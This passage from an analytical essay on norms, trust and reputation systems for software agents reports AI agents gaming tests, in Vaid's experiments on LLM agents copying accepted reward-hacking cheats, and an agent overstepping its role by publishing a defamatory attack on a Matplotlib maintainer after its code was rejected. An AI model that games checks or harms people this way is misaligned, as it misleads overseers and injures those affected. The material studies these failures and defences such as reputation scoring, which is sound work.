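- **Repair:** the auction house offers the item to the next-highest bidder

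Without a deadline, the buyer would be in breach as soon as it won, before it could pay. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues therefore count a violation only after the agent has had time to react.

Someone must also carry out the sanction. Aldewereld and colleagues give this job to an enforcer agent, which is itself obliged to deduct the credit. If it doesn't, the institution can record a violation by the enforcer.

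### What strangers need for a norm to work

The auction house has a record of every message, an enforcer and a credit account for each bidder, but two strangers who meet through a public directory may have none of these. A norm can support trust between them only if both hold it, someone sees violations, someone takes on the burden of punishing violators, and the punishment matters to the violator.

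Two parties may not hold the same norm, because a rule can be a norm in one population and unknown in another. Even if they do, they can disagree about what it covers. For example, a buyer and a translator may both believe in confidentiality, but only the buyer thinks that sending passages to the company hosting the translator's language model counts as disclosure.

Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues grade rules by how hard it is to check for violations. A system can verify at any moment whether a user has permission to open a file. Other checks are too demanding to run constantly, so the system makes them at random, as airport security does with passengers. Some checks need a person's judgment, for example on whether a database entry is correct. Spotting a bad translation also takes such judgment. The hardest violations to check for are acts that the system cannot observe, such as a secret message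 between two auctioneers. A leak of the takeover terms also falls into this group.

Hidden violations can also make people think a norm is more widely followed than it is. Bicchieri suggests that norms about private conduct may last longer than others because nobody sees how many people break them, and may collapse quickly once people find out. Buyers could trust translators' discretion for years because nobody had traced the leaks to them.

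Punishing someone takes time or money, even if the punishment is only a public complaint. Suppose a buyer traces a leak and could warn others by spending $300 of staff time on writing up the evidence. If the warning saves each of 100 later customers $20, it is worth $2,000 in total, but the buyer receives none of that. Each victim may therefore leave the job to someone else. Institutions solve this by paying or obliging an enforcer, as the auction house does.

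Finally, the punishment has to matter to the violator. Balke and colleagues observe that breaching a social norm changes a person's standing, as when someone who fails to help a friend loses status in their circle. Losing standing deters only those who value it. They conclude that if a designer can assume nothing about an agent's motives, regimentation is the only option left.

An agent's principal may care about norms even if the agent does not. Noriega and colleagues expect regulation to be useful where agents deal with each other repeatedly, others can see what they do, someone manages their identities, and there is some liability for their actions. A one-off job given to an untraceable translator might meet none of these conditions.

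### Conventions among language models

Human conventions often arise without anyone setting them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether the same happens among LLM agents.

The experiment used populations of 24 agents, all running the same model. At each step, a program picked two agents at random and asked each to choose a name from a list of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five games. Its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a group, and nothing rewarded the population as a whole for agreeing.

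With three of the four models, every population settled on a single letter by about round 15. The fourth and oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, and so did agents choosing among 26 letters.

The agents reached agreement by keeping a letter that had just matched and switching after a mismatch. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 did this after 99.4 per cent of matches and 97.3 per cent of mismatches. These agents also showed a preference for M that testing them singly would have missed. They chose Q and M about equally often on their first move, but by the third game they chose M 56 per cent of the time, because they did not treat equivalent histories of Q and M alike. Later agents then met M more often in successful games, which reinforced the preference.

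Ashery and colleagues next took populations that had already agreed on one letter and added committed agents that always played the other. Once the committed group was large enough, everyone else switched. Similar experiments with people point to a threshold of about 25 per cent. Among the LLM agents, the threshold ranged from 2 per cent (about one agent in a population of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter the population had started with. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

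These are conventions in the strict sense, since every agent gained by matching the others and none had a reason to cheat. The results therefore do not show that LLM agents would keep a secret when revealing it would benefit them. They suggest that common practices among agents can change quickly, and a principal that wanted to change one could run the committed agents itself. The experiments also did not test a mix of agents built on different models, which an open ecosystem would contain.

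### How an accepted cheat spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies a rule that agents had a reason to break. Reward hacking means earning a pass by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Vaid fixed the design and predictions in advance, then ran 17 experiments on six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. About 80 per cent of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna, so most of the results describe that model.

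Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tampering with tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

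When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared file showing the code teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, 33 per cent cheated even though the file was empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without it.

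Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the file, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The cheats in that experiment came from the agents themselves, so the difference may have arisen partly because some teams had problems that were easier to cheat on. Vaid planted the cheats in later experiments, which rules this out. The table shows the share of agents that cheated in one of these later experiments.

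| Model | No accepted cheat in the file | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for every Claude model or setting, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

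Rejecting the cheat only partly deterred agents from copying it. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat and the verdict still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no label showing whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Some agents cheated before any neighbour had, so copying does not explain all of the cheating. Cheating also depended on the problem. On one of the two problems the share of cheats reached 30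 per cent after three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, while on the other nobody cheated in 3,055 attempts.

Warnings worked well if they came early. In teams whose file contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One chat message from an honest agent, naming the faulty test and the rule, cut the number to 12, and two messages cut it to 2. But when the system had already accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that honest agents' warnings reach the team before then.

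Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission to cheat. This fits Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a norm only while they believe that others do. Every agent had the rule in its instructions, but the evidence of what others did and what the system tolerated changed. Another possibility is that the agents learned a method, since the file gave them code that passed a test correct code could not pass. That would explain why so many copied a cheat that had been rejected. Both explanations may be true.

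Under either explanation, a norm gives a buyer less reason to trust an agent. A translation agent tested alone might respect confidentiality almost every time, then start sending passages to outside services after seeing other agents do so and have their work accepted. The buyer would need to know what the agent has seen as well as how it was trained. An automated check can set the wrong norm, as the faulty test did here, even if no agent or person decided that cheating was acceptable.

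Something similar seems to have happened outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of agents in which unwanted behaviour apparently spread through a message board, and likens this to an incident at the UK AI Security Institute. It has found no evidence so far that any agent in the swarm tried to report or stop the others. The agents probably found the board only when they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have reinforced their cheating more than it caused it.

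### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. After a surge of poor AI-generated contributions, they began to require that a human who understands the code take part in every submission. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement. According to Willison (2026), the agent was responding to a request that the project had labelled a "good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed the proposal as a matter of routine.

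The agent then published an attack on Shambaugh, about 1,100 words long. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh writes that the agent had searched his past contributions and personal information, presented invented details as fact, and accused him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition. It later posted an apology and kept submitting code to other projects.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator described the project as a social experiment and denied having ordered the post or read it beforehand. Shambaugh gives a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote the post while posing as an AI. Shambaugh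 found that the agent published the post eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which supports the first possibility.

If the most likely account is true, the two sides applied different norms. The maintainers expected contributors to accept a refusal and to have a human involved. The agent argued in its post that projects should judge code on its merits, whoever wrote it. Its personality file also included instructions such as "Don't stand down" and to push back when necessary. The same file prohibited obnoxious behavior, in cruder words, so the agent had a rule against what it did and other instructions that encouraged it.

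The violation was easy to see because the agent had published it under its own name, but for several days nobody could tell who operated the agent. Much of the work of responding fell to Shambaugh, who spent hours that day on a public reply. The operator could easily have imposed a far more effective sanction by switching the agent off, but instead told it "you should act more professional" and left it running for six days after the attack.

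The clearest failure was that neither the agent nor its operator had much to lose. Anonymity protected the operator from criticism, and the agent could continue working elsewhere. Shambaugh contrasts this with the case of Ars Technica, a technology news site that covered the story using quotations an AI tool had fabricated. Readers knew whom to blame, and both the site and the reporter apologised because they depend on readers' trust.

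An operator can shut down an autonomous agent, contrary to a comment from the agent's account arguing that operators can do little to correct one beyond adding a note to its instructions. After Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, its account became inactive. If the operator had ordered the attack, the agent may have had no conflict of norms, but the lack of any penalty for the operator would matter even more.

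### Norms learned from human text

LLM agents may follow human norms even when nobody can punish them. As Vaid notes, language models learn from human writing and reproduce some patterns of human judgment, and developers then train them to produce work that people prefer. A translation agent has probably encountered the idea that translators keep secrets, so the buyer need not explain it. Shambaugh is more pessimistic and argues that an agent escapes the pressures that keep people honest when people cannot trace it and can edit or copy it at will.

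Norms can hold without punishment. According to Bicchieri, many people follow norms merely because others expect them to. In Vaid's experiments, 93 per cent of lone agents obeyed the rule, although their instructions threatened no penalty. Early warnings also sharply reduced cheating, even though cheaters lost nothing when warned. Disapproval seems to influence these agents mainly because they learn from it which rule applies, whether or not they feel anything.

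However, information only helps while the agent has it. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. The effect of the bad example had largely disappeared, and the effect of a reprimand might disappear just as easily. Unlike people, who usually remember being shamed, an agent that starts each job afresh may need the same warning every time.

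Agents trained on human writing also learn norms that a buyer would not want. That writing includes many angry public denunciations, and the attack on Shambaugh followed the same pattern. Ashery and colleagues report that efforts to instil human norms in language models have had mixed results, and that agents struggle to represent several cultures or norms that change over time.

The principal's instructions can also override what the model learned. MJ Rathbun's personality file was a page of ordinary English with none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. If a few lines in it about standing firm helped turn a coding assistant against a volunteer, a translation bureau that wanted to keep its clients' documents might only need to tell its agent to save a copy of each one for quality control.

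## How reputation scores are computed

A buyer cannot read the instructions that a translation bureau has given its agent, but it may be able to find out how the agent treated earlier customers. A reputation score condenses those customers' reports into a number. The score can help buyers pick out the better translators, and it can lead translators to behave better to avoid losing business over a bad record. Giardini, Conte and Paolucci (2017), in *Reputation for Complex Societies*, call these uses partner selection and social control.

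A score can inform buyers without disciplining sellers. If a translation agent is careless and its principal ignores the ratings, buyers can still use them to avoid it. A bureau about to close may have an accurate record and no reason to protect it. Discipline also depends on buyers acting on what they read. Giardini and colleagues describe online reputation systems as only moderately efficient. In the studies they review, a good reputation slightly raised the prices buyers would pay, and bad ratings lowered prices by more.

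Computer scientists have designed most of their formulas for the first job, telling good agents from bad ones.

### Counting good and bad outcomes

Many early systems simply added up ratings. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, derived a score from probability theory instead. For an agent with r good outcomes and s bad ones:

expected quality = (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2)

The method assumes that each agent has an unknown success rate between 0 and 1. Before any ratings arrive, it treats every rate as equally likely, so the best estimate is 0.5. Each rating makes some rates more likely and others less so. The resulting probabilities form a beta distribution, and the agent's score is the average of that distribution. This score equals the agent's share of good jobs, counted as if it had started with one good job and one bad one.

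| Record | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 1 ÷ 2 | 0.500 |
| 7 good, 1 bad | 8 ÷ 10 | 0.800 |
| 98 good, 2 bad | 99 ÷ 102 | 0.971 |
| 98 good, 3 bad | 99 ÷ 103 | 0.961 |

If the third bad outcome in the last row is the sale of the takeover terms, the translator's score falls by only 0.01, because the formula counts jobs without weighting them by harm. A badly translated brochure would lower the score as much as this $20,000 leak. The same leak would have lowered the score of the agent in the second row by 0.07, so a betrayal reduces an agent's score less when the agent has a longer good record.

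The score also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. An agent with one good outcome in two gets 0.5, and so does an agent with 100 in 200. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (Wang, Hang and Singh, 2011) therefore uses a second number, certainty, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the evidence has moved the probabilities away from the newcomer's flat spread. By the paper's formula, certainty is about 0.19 for one good outcome in two and about 0.82 for 100 in 200. A cautious buyer can reject agents with low certainty even if their scores are high.

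Neither number corrects for missing ratings. Giardini and colleagues note that many customers leave no feedback and that those who do tend to give praise. Suppose a translator satisfies 80 customers out of 100, and that half of the satisfied customers leave a rating but only a quarter of the others do. The record then contains 40 good ratings and 5 bad ones, which gives a score of 0.87. If every customer left a rating, the score would be 0.79.

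### Forgetting old ratings and weighting large jobs

Jøsang and Ismail offer two adjustments that make a single betrayal count for more. One is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. The system multiplies the old totals of r and s by this factor before adding each new rating. A factor of 1 keeps all past ratings at full weight, and a factor of 0 keeps only the latest rating.

With a factor of 0.9, a long spotless record levels off at r = 10, since each new job adds 1 and fading removes a tenth of the total. The score then cannot rise above 11 ÷ 12, or 0.917. One betrayal cuts it to 0.833, a fall eight times as large as the one in the table. But the betrayal fades at the same rate as the good jobs, so the score is back to 0.888 after ten more good jobs and 0.907 after twenty.

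With a low factor, the score reflects changes in behaviour early but is based on little evidence. Programmers usually set the factor by hand, but Wang and colleagues adjust it automatically according to how much each agent's behaviour has varied. In their simulations, this gave accurate estimates for agents that often changed their behaviour.

The other adjustment gives more weight to ratings of valuable transactions. If an ordinary $200 job has a weight of 1 and the leak of a $20,000 document has a weight of 100, the translator's record becomes 98 good and 102 bad, and its score drops to 0.49, about the same as a newcomer's. This works only if the system has a value for the document. If it weights jobs by price, the leak again counts as one bad outcome. In either case the score falls after the leak, which helps the next buyer but not the one who lost the document.

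Weighting can also make it slower to build a good record on trivial work before a theft. Fifty good ratings for $20 brochures would normally give a score of 0.981, but if each has a weight of only 0.1, the score is 0.857. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805, two of whom had earned good ratings by making honest sales and praising each other.

### Weighing what other agents report

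A buyer who has never used a particular translator needs reports from others who have. A central service like eBay or a public blockchain registry like ERC-8004 can collect such reports. Without either, the buyer's agent can ask agents it already knows, and those that haven't used the translator can suggest others to ask.

Some of these witnesses may lie, so Jøsang and Ismail discount each report according to the witness's own reputation. A favourable report from a witness with three good ratings and no bad ones counts as half a report. It counts as 0.29 of a report if the witness has three good and three bad ratings, and as zero if the witness has no ratings. This limits the damage from newly created fake customers. However, it treats a good supplier as a truthful witness, and a translator with an excellent record might still lie about a competitor.

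Wang and colleagues judge witnesses by the accuracy of their past reports. After dealing with a provider, the buyer compares its own experience with what each witness told it. Suppose the provider did ten good jobs for the buyer, but one witness had reported a single bad job and another had reported 100 bad jobs. Neither report matched the buyer's experience, but the second witness loses more trust because it claimed far more evidence. TRAVOS, which Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006) review in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, also weights witnesses by how well their reports have matched the buyer's experience. A buyer new to the market cannot use this method because it has no experience to compare the reports with.

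ReGreT, which Sabater i Mir (2003) presents in *Trust and reputation for agent societies*, uses social relations to judge whether a witness is credible. A buyer might discount a complaint from the translator's rival, for example, or praise from its business partner. ReGreT combines the buyer's own experience with three kinds of reputation:

- **Witness reputation** comes from other agents' reports.
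- **Neighbourhood reputation** comes from the reputations of agents connected to the translator.
- **System reputation** is a default value for agents in a given role, such as sellers.

ReGreT also lets agents specify what they mean by "good". As Ramchurn and colleagues explain, one customer may call a travel agent good because of its low prices and another because of the seats it reserves.

ReGreT requires the buyer to have a map of who competes and cooperates with whom, but Huynh and colleagues object that it includes no way to build one. According to Ramchurn and colleagues, ReGreT also does not handle witnesses that lie strategically. Huynh and colleagues describe a scheme by Jurca and Faltings that uses payments to encourage honesty. Brokers buy and sell reports, and agents that report falsely gradually lose money. The scheme guarantees this only for reports of "cheated" or "cooperated",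 and the guarantee may fail for finer ratings.

### Combining four sources in FIRE

Huynh and colleagues designed the FIRE model for open systems in which any one source of information may be missing. It uses four sources, each weighted by a coefficient.

| Source | Example for the translation job | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Own experience | The buyer's ratings of this translator's earlier work | 2 |
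| Role rules | A rule that agents with the same owner are honest with each other | 2 |
| Witnesses | Ratings from other customers whom the buyer's agent tracks down | 1 |
| Certified references | Ratings signed by past customers, which the translator presents itself | 0.5 |

Ratings run from −1 to +1. For each source based on past conduct, FIRE averages the ratings, halving each rating's weight every five rounds of trading. It also calculates a reliability between 0 and 1, which rises with the number of recent ratings and falls if they disagree. The overall score is an average across the sources, each weighted by its coefficient times its reliability.

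Suppose the buyer has no experience of the translator and no rule that applies. Two witnesses have just rated it 0.6, and the translator presents ten new references that all rate it 1. With the default settings, the reliability is 0.75 for the witnesses and almost 1 for the references. The score is then (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) ÷ 1.25, or 0.76. Huynh and colleagues gave references the lowest coefficient because a sensible agent shows only its best ones, but here the references still raise the score from 0.60 to 0.76.

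To test FIRE, Huynh and colleagues simulated a market with 10 good providers, 40 ordinary ones, 45 bad ones and 5 erratic ones. Each transaction was worth between −10 and +10 to the customer. By their fifth transaction, customers using FIRE gained 5.06 on average, compared with 3.53 for those using SPORAS, an older model with a central record. Customers who chose at random did worst. References greatly sped up learning in FIRE. In a separate comparison, FIRE customers gained 5.02 in their fifth transaction with references and 0.40 without them. When every provider was erratic, no model did better than chance.

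In these tests every witness told the truth, which Huynh and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic for an open system. Huynh's *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2006) later added a way to judge witnesses' credibility and tested it against lying witnesses and exaggerated references.

The simulated providers were also simpler than real cheats. Huynh and colleagues mention that a provider might exploit its good reputation to behave selfishly, yet providers in their simulation changed at random, with a 2 per cent chance per round of switching to another type. FIRE coped well with these changes, but the simulation did not test it against providers that wait for a valuable customer before cheating.

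### EigenTrust and the agents trusted in advance

A witness's credibility depends on what others think of it, and their credibility depends on others in turn. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina handle this circularity by calculating everyone's score at once. They designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks, where users download files from strangers and some of the files are fake.

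Suppose agents A, B and C translate for one another, and the network's designers trust A in advance. The calculation has three steps.

1. **Subtract bad outcomes from good ones.** A has received nine good jobs and one bad one from B, which gives 8, and three good and one bad from C, which gives 2. Negative results count as zero.
2. **Turn each agent's results into shares that add up to 1.** A gives 0.8 of its trust to B and 0.2 to C. Suppose B and C each divide their trust equally between the other two agents. Because of this step, an agent cannot help its friends by giving them enormous ratings.
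3. **Pass trust along until the scores settle.** In each round, every agent hands out 80 per cent of its current score according to its shares. The remaining 20 per cent goes to the agents trusted in advance, here only A. (The 20 per cent is a setting that designers can change.)

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
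| 3 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Final | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

In round 1, for example, B receives 0.8 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.64 from A. In the end B scores higher than C because A, whose opinion counts most, had better results with B. The scores are relative, so they show that B has a better reputation than C but not whether either is good.

The choice of agents to trust in advance can determine the scores. Suppose B and C are accomplices that rate only each other, and A has had no good work from either. In EigenTrust, an agent with nobody to trust gives its trust to those trusted in advance. If only A is trusted in advance, A keeps all the trust and B and C score zero. If the designers mistakenly chose B instead, B would score 0.56, C 0.44 and A zero. If they chose nobody and A spread its trust evenly among all three agents, A's score would shrink by two-thirds each round until B and C had half each.

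Kamvar and colleagues call these trusted agents essential and suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers. In an open ecosystem, unrelated principals would have to agree on which agents to trust and would need a safe way to compute the scores. In a version without a central server, several other agents calculate each agent's score and settle differences by majority vote, which a group controlling over 40 per cent of the network could influence.

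Kamvar and colleagues simulated networks of up to a few hundred users under several kinds of attack, and discussed two others without simulating them.

| What the attackers did | Result with EigenTrust |
|---|---|
| Always sent fakes and rated one another highly (40 per cent of users) | About 10 per cent of downloads were fakes, compared with 87 per cent without EigenTrust |
| Sent genuine files half the time (27 per cent of users) | 28 per cent of downloads were fakes |
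| Split into two groups, one sending genuine files and vouching for the other, which sent fakes (39 per cent of users) | About 5,000 fake downloads at a cost of 500 genuine files |
| Posed as thousands of users | Not simulated; Kamvar and colleagues propose making new identities costly |
| Sent one infected file in every 100 | Not simulated; EigenTrust does not address this attack |

The 10 per cent in the first row includes mistakes by honest users, who sent a bad file 5 per cent of the time. Dividing the work between two groups was the most efficient of the simulated attacks. When attackers each sent a mixture of genuine and fake files, the same 500 genuine files led to only about 2,500 downloads of fake ones. EigenTrust was vulnerable to the two groups because it treats users who supply good files as honest judges of others.

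The attack with one infected file in 100 most resembles the buyer's problem. An agent that betrays one customer in 100 would have a beta score of 0.98 even if every victim reported it.

### Agents that do not respond to incentives

The beta formula gives each agent a single success rate. ElSalamouny (2009) calls this a static model, because the rate never changes, and lists several other systems that use it. Forgetting factors account for an agent that gets better or worse over time, but not for one that chooses when to cheat.

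Wang and colleagues state this limit. They assume that each agent has a fixed type, meaning that its trustworthiness does not depend on rewards or penalties and that it treats all its partners alike. They aim to distinguish good agents from bad ones, not to make agents behave well. The assumption is reasonable for a weather service that sends everyone the same forecast. It also fits most of the simulated attackers. For example, some of Kamvar and colleagues' attackers mixed genuine and fake files at a set rate, regardless of each file's value.

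One reputation score cannot easily both predict an agent's behavior and deter bad behavior, because each use assumes a different kind of agent. An agent with a fixed type behaves the same way whatever its incentives, so its past is a fair guide to its future, but the threat of a bad rating will not change what it does. A strategic agent does respond to that threat, but its past is a poor guide whenever the incentives change. For example, a record of keeping 98 worthless brochures private is little evidence that such an agent would protect data it could sell.

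### Applying a score to the takeover terms

Suppose the translator earned its 0.971 by translating 100 brochures. The buyer can reasonably expect a good translation of another brochure about 97 times in 100. Translating the takeover terms is a different kind of job. In their simulation, Huynh and colleagues assume that an agent's performance in one service, such as news, is generally independent of its performance in another, such as banking. If legal translation and brochure translation were also independent, the translator's score for the takeover terms would be 0.5, the same as a newcomer's. The right score is probably between 0.5 and 0.971, since both jobs require a good command of the two languages.

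The score is even less useful for confidentiality. FIRE can keep separate ratings for qualities such as accuracy and honesty, but customers cannot rate leaks they never discover. The translator's confidentiality record should therefore be empty, with a score of 0.5 that reflects a lack of evidence, not a prediction that half of all documents will leak.

Even a perfect record might not be long enough. Suppose customers could detect every leak and the translator had completed r confidential jobs without one. By the beta formula, the chance of a leak in the next job is 1 ÷ (r + 2). If disclosing a document would cost $20,000, the expected loss equals the $200 fee after 98 such jobs and falls to $20 only after 998. These estimates apply only if the earlier documents were also worth stealing.

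## How strategic agents exploit reputation

Besides waiting for a job worth cheating on, a strategic agent can discard a bad record or invent a good one. Designers of trust models have often ignored such behaviour. *The Scalability of Trustless Trust* (Harz and Boman, 2018) draws on a review of 25 models, only nine of which accounted for cheats.

### Five trust systems against planned cheating

*Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) tested five systems in a simulated market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random on half their sales, and a third followed a cheating strategy. An honest seller kept a quarter of the price as profit. A cheat delivered nothing and kept the whole price, so it could earn as much as an honest seller from a quarter of the sales. Buyers found out after 14 days whether a seller had cheated them, and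 they always reported the outcome truthfully.

In Tran and Cohen's system, buyers learn only from their own purchases. The beta formula and TRAVOS also use other buyers' reports. In Yu and Singh's system, a buyer with too little experience of its own asks its neighbours. In Kerr and Cohen's own system, Basic Trunits, a seller must set aside enough units of trust to cover each sale, and loses them if it cheats.

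The table gives the average cheat's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's. Above 100, cheating paid better than honesty.

| What the cheats did | Tran and Cohen | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated at random | 122 | 63 | 58 | 82 | 0 |
| Dealt honestly for 45 days, cheated for 15, then opened new accounts | 139 | 59 | 74 | 270 | 101 |
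| Dealt honestly on small sales and cheated on large ones | 146 | 126 | 225 | 200 | 35 |
| Always cheated and kept opening new accounts | 5,573 | 229 | 310 | 263 | 292 |
| Sold honestly, but through many accounts at once | 332 | 307 | 318 | 492 | 521 |
| Ran the three planned cheating strategies together | 6,765 | 288 | 613 | 723 | 578 |

Four of the five systems would have passed a test that used only random cheats, as many earlier tests did. The last row shows that a cheat need not know which system it faces, because it can run each strategy on a separate account and lose nothing when one fails.

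Each figure comes from a single run, although Kerr and Cohen found that results varied little between runs. The large share of attackers and the free supply of accounts favoured the cheats, while the trust systems benefited from honest reports. Kerr and Cohen also did not tune the attacks to do the most damage.

### Betrayal after a good record

A seller with a good record can take many orders before its customers find out that it has stopped delivering. In the table, this strategy did best against Yu and Singh's system. The beta formula and TRAVOS worked well against it because, after the first betrayals, buyers had found reliable sellers and preferred them to unknown ones.

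Faster feedback shortens the period in which the seller can cheat, and escrow can withhold its payment, but neither does much about a leak.

A seller that plans to leave the market has no further use for its reputation, so it can cheat without losing anything it values. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2010 Cabral and Hortaçsu found signs of this on eBay, where negative feedback on sellers rose by 44 per cent before they left. To deter such a seller, a market must be able to take away something the seller will still want after leaving. Harz and Boman propose a deposit that an agent gets back when it leaves, unless it has been dishonest. However, an agent that translated the terms of a takeover could still collect its deposit first and sell the terms afterwards.

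### Cheating only on large jobs

If every rating counts equally, a seller can earn good ratings on cheap sales and then cheat on expensive ones. Kerr and Cohen had their cheating sellers keep a minimum ratio of honest to dishonest sales, so that their scores stayed fairly high. Cheating in this way was profitable in every system except Basic Trunits. TRAVOS did much worse than the beta formula, partly because a TRAVOS buyer with enough experience of a seller ignores other buyers' warnings.

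Basic Trunits resisted this attack because the units a seller gains or loses depend on the value of the sale. A translator that had only handled $20 brochures would not have enough units for a $20,000 sale. But translating the takeover terms would count as only a $200 sale, as it does when ratings are weighted by price. Sellers can also build up more units than their normal business requires, then cheat with the surplus and still have enough units for that business.

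### Whitewashing and the dues newcomers pay

Whitewashing works whenever a system ranks strangers above known cheats. Under the beta formula, a translator with one good job and four bad ones has a score of 0.29, which rises to 0.5 if it opens a new account. In Kerr and Cohen's market, sellers that never delivered anything and kept changing accounts earned more than twice as much as honest sellers under every system tested.

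The obvious defence is to treat newcomers worse. Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (working paper 1999, journal article 2001) calculates how much worse, and how much payoff is lost as a result. In its model, players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the victim gets −1. After each round, newcomers replace a fixed share of the players.

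If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round, and nobody gains by cheating. If players can change names freely, a cheater can collect the payoff of 2 and return as a newcomer. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers must "pay their dues" to become established, by cooperating even though established players sometimes cheat them.

Suppose the population is large and a tenth of the players leave after each round. Friedman and Resnick's formula then requires established players to cheat newcomers in about 58 per cent of their meetings. A newcomer expects −0.05 in its first round instead of 1, while an established player expects 1.06. A player who cheats and changes its name therefore gains 1 now but, if it stays in the market, loses 1.11 in the next round. Its chance of staying is 90 per cent, so the expected loss cancels the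 gain.

Honest newcomers lose under this arrangement, but they recover part of the loss later, when they are established and can cheat newcomers in turn. On average, each player still loses about 0.53 over a lifetime that would otherwise be worth 10, and a player who leaves early may lose more.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can do much better than this in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. One alternative is for everyone to trust newcomers until somebody cheats and then stop cooperating altogether. That threat would deter cheating in theory, but one mistake or one malicious player would end all cooperation.

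In practice, dues can be milder than outright cheating. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. A new translation agent might have to accept a low fee, or payment only after the buyer has checked the work.

An entry fee could replace dues, but it works poorly when some participants are much richer than others. Suppose a rich player feels the loss of money only a hundredth as much as a poor one. The fee would have to exceed 100 to cancel a rich player's gain of 1 from cheating. A poor player expects to gain only 10 from a lifetime in the market, so it would not join.

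Friedman and Resnick prefer identifiers that nobody can replace. An intermediary checks each applicant's identity and issues one identifier per person for a given market, so the holder cannot start again under a new one. The intermediary signs the identifier without seeing it, using a blind signature, which keeps the holder anonymous. For software agents, the limit would have to apply to principals, because a principal can create new agents at will.

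### Sybil attacks

A whitewasher uses its identities one after another, while a Sybil attacker uses many at once. The computer scientist John Douceur concluded in 2002 that a system without a central authority to vouch for identities can prevent Sybil attacks only under unrealistic assumptions.

A Sybil attacker can profit without lying about its work or cheating customers. If two unknown sellers offer the same product, each has a 50 per cent chance of the sale. If one of them lists it under nine names, its chance rises to 90 per cent. Kerr and Cohen found that sellers who did this and delivered every order earned three to five times as much as other honest sellers. If the seller behind the nine names is a cheat, the buyer has only a 10 per cent chance of finding the honest seller. The buyer also learns little from being cheated, since the cheat can abandon the name it used.

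Language models make it easier for one seller to commit fraud under multiple names. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) studies a single LLM agent that runs several seller identities and words each fraudulent listing differently, which might keep buyers from noticing that the listings are connected.

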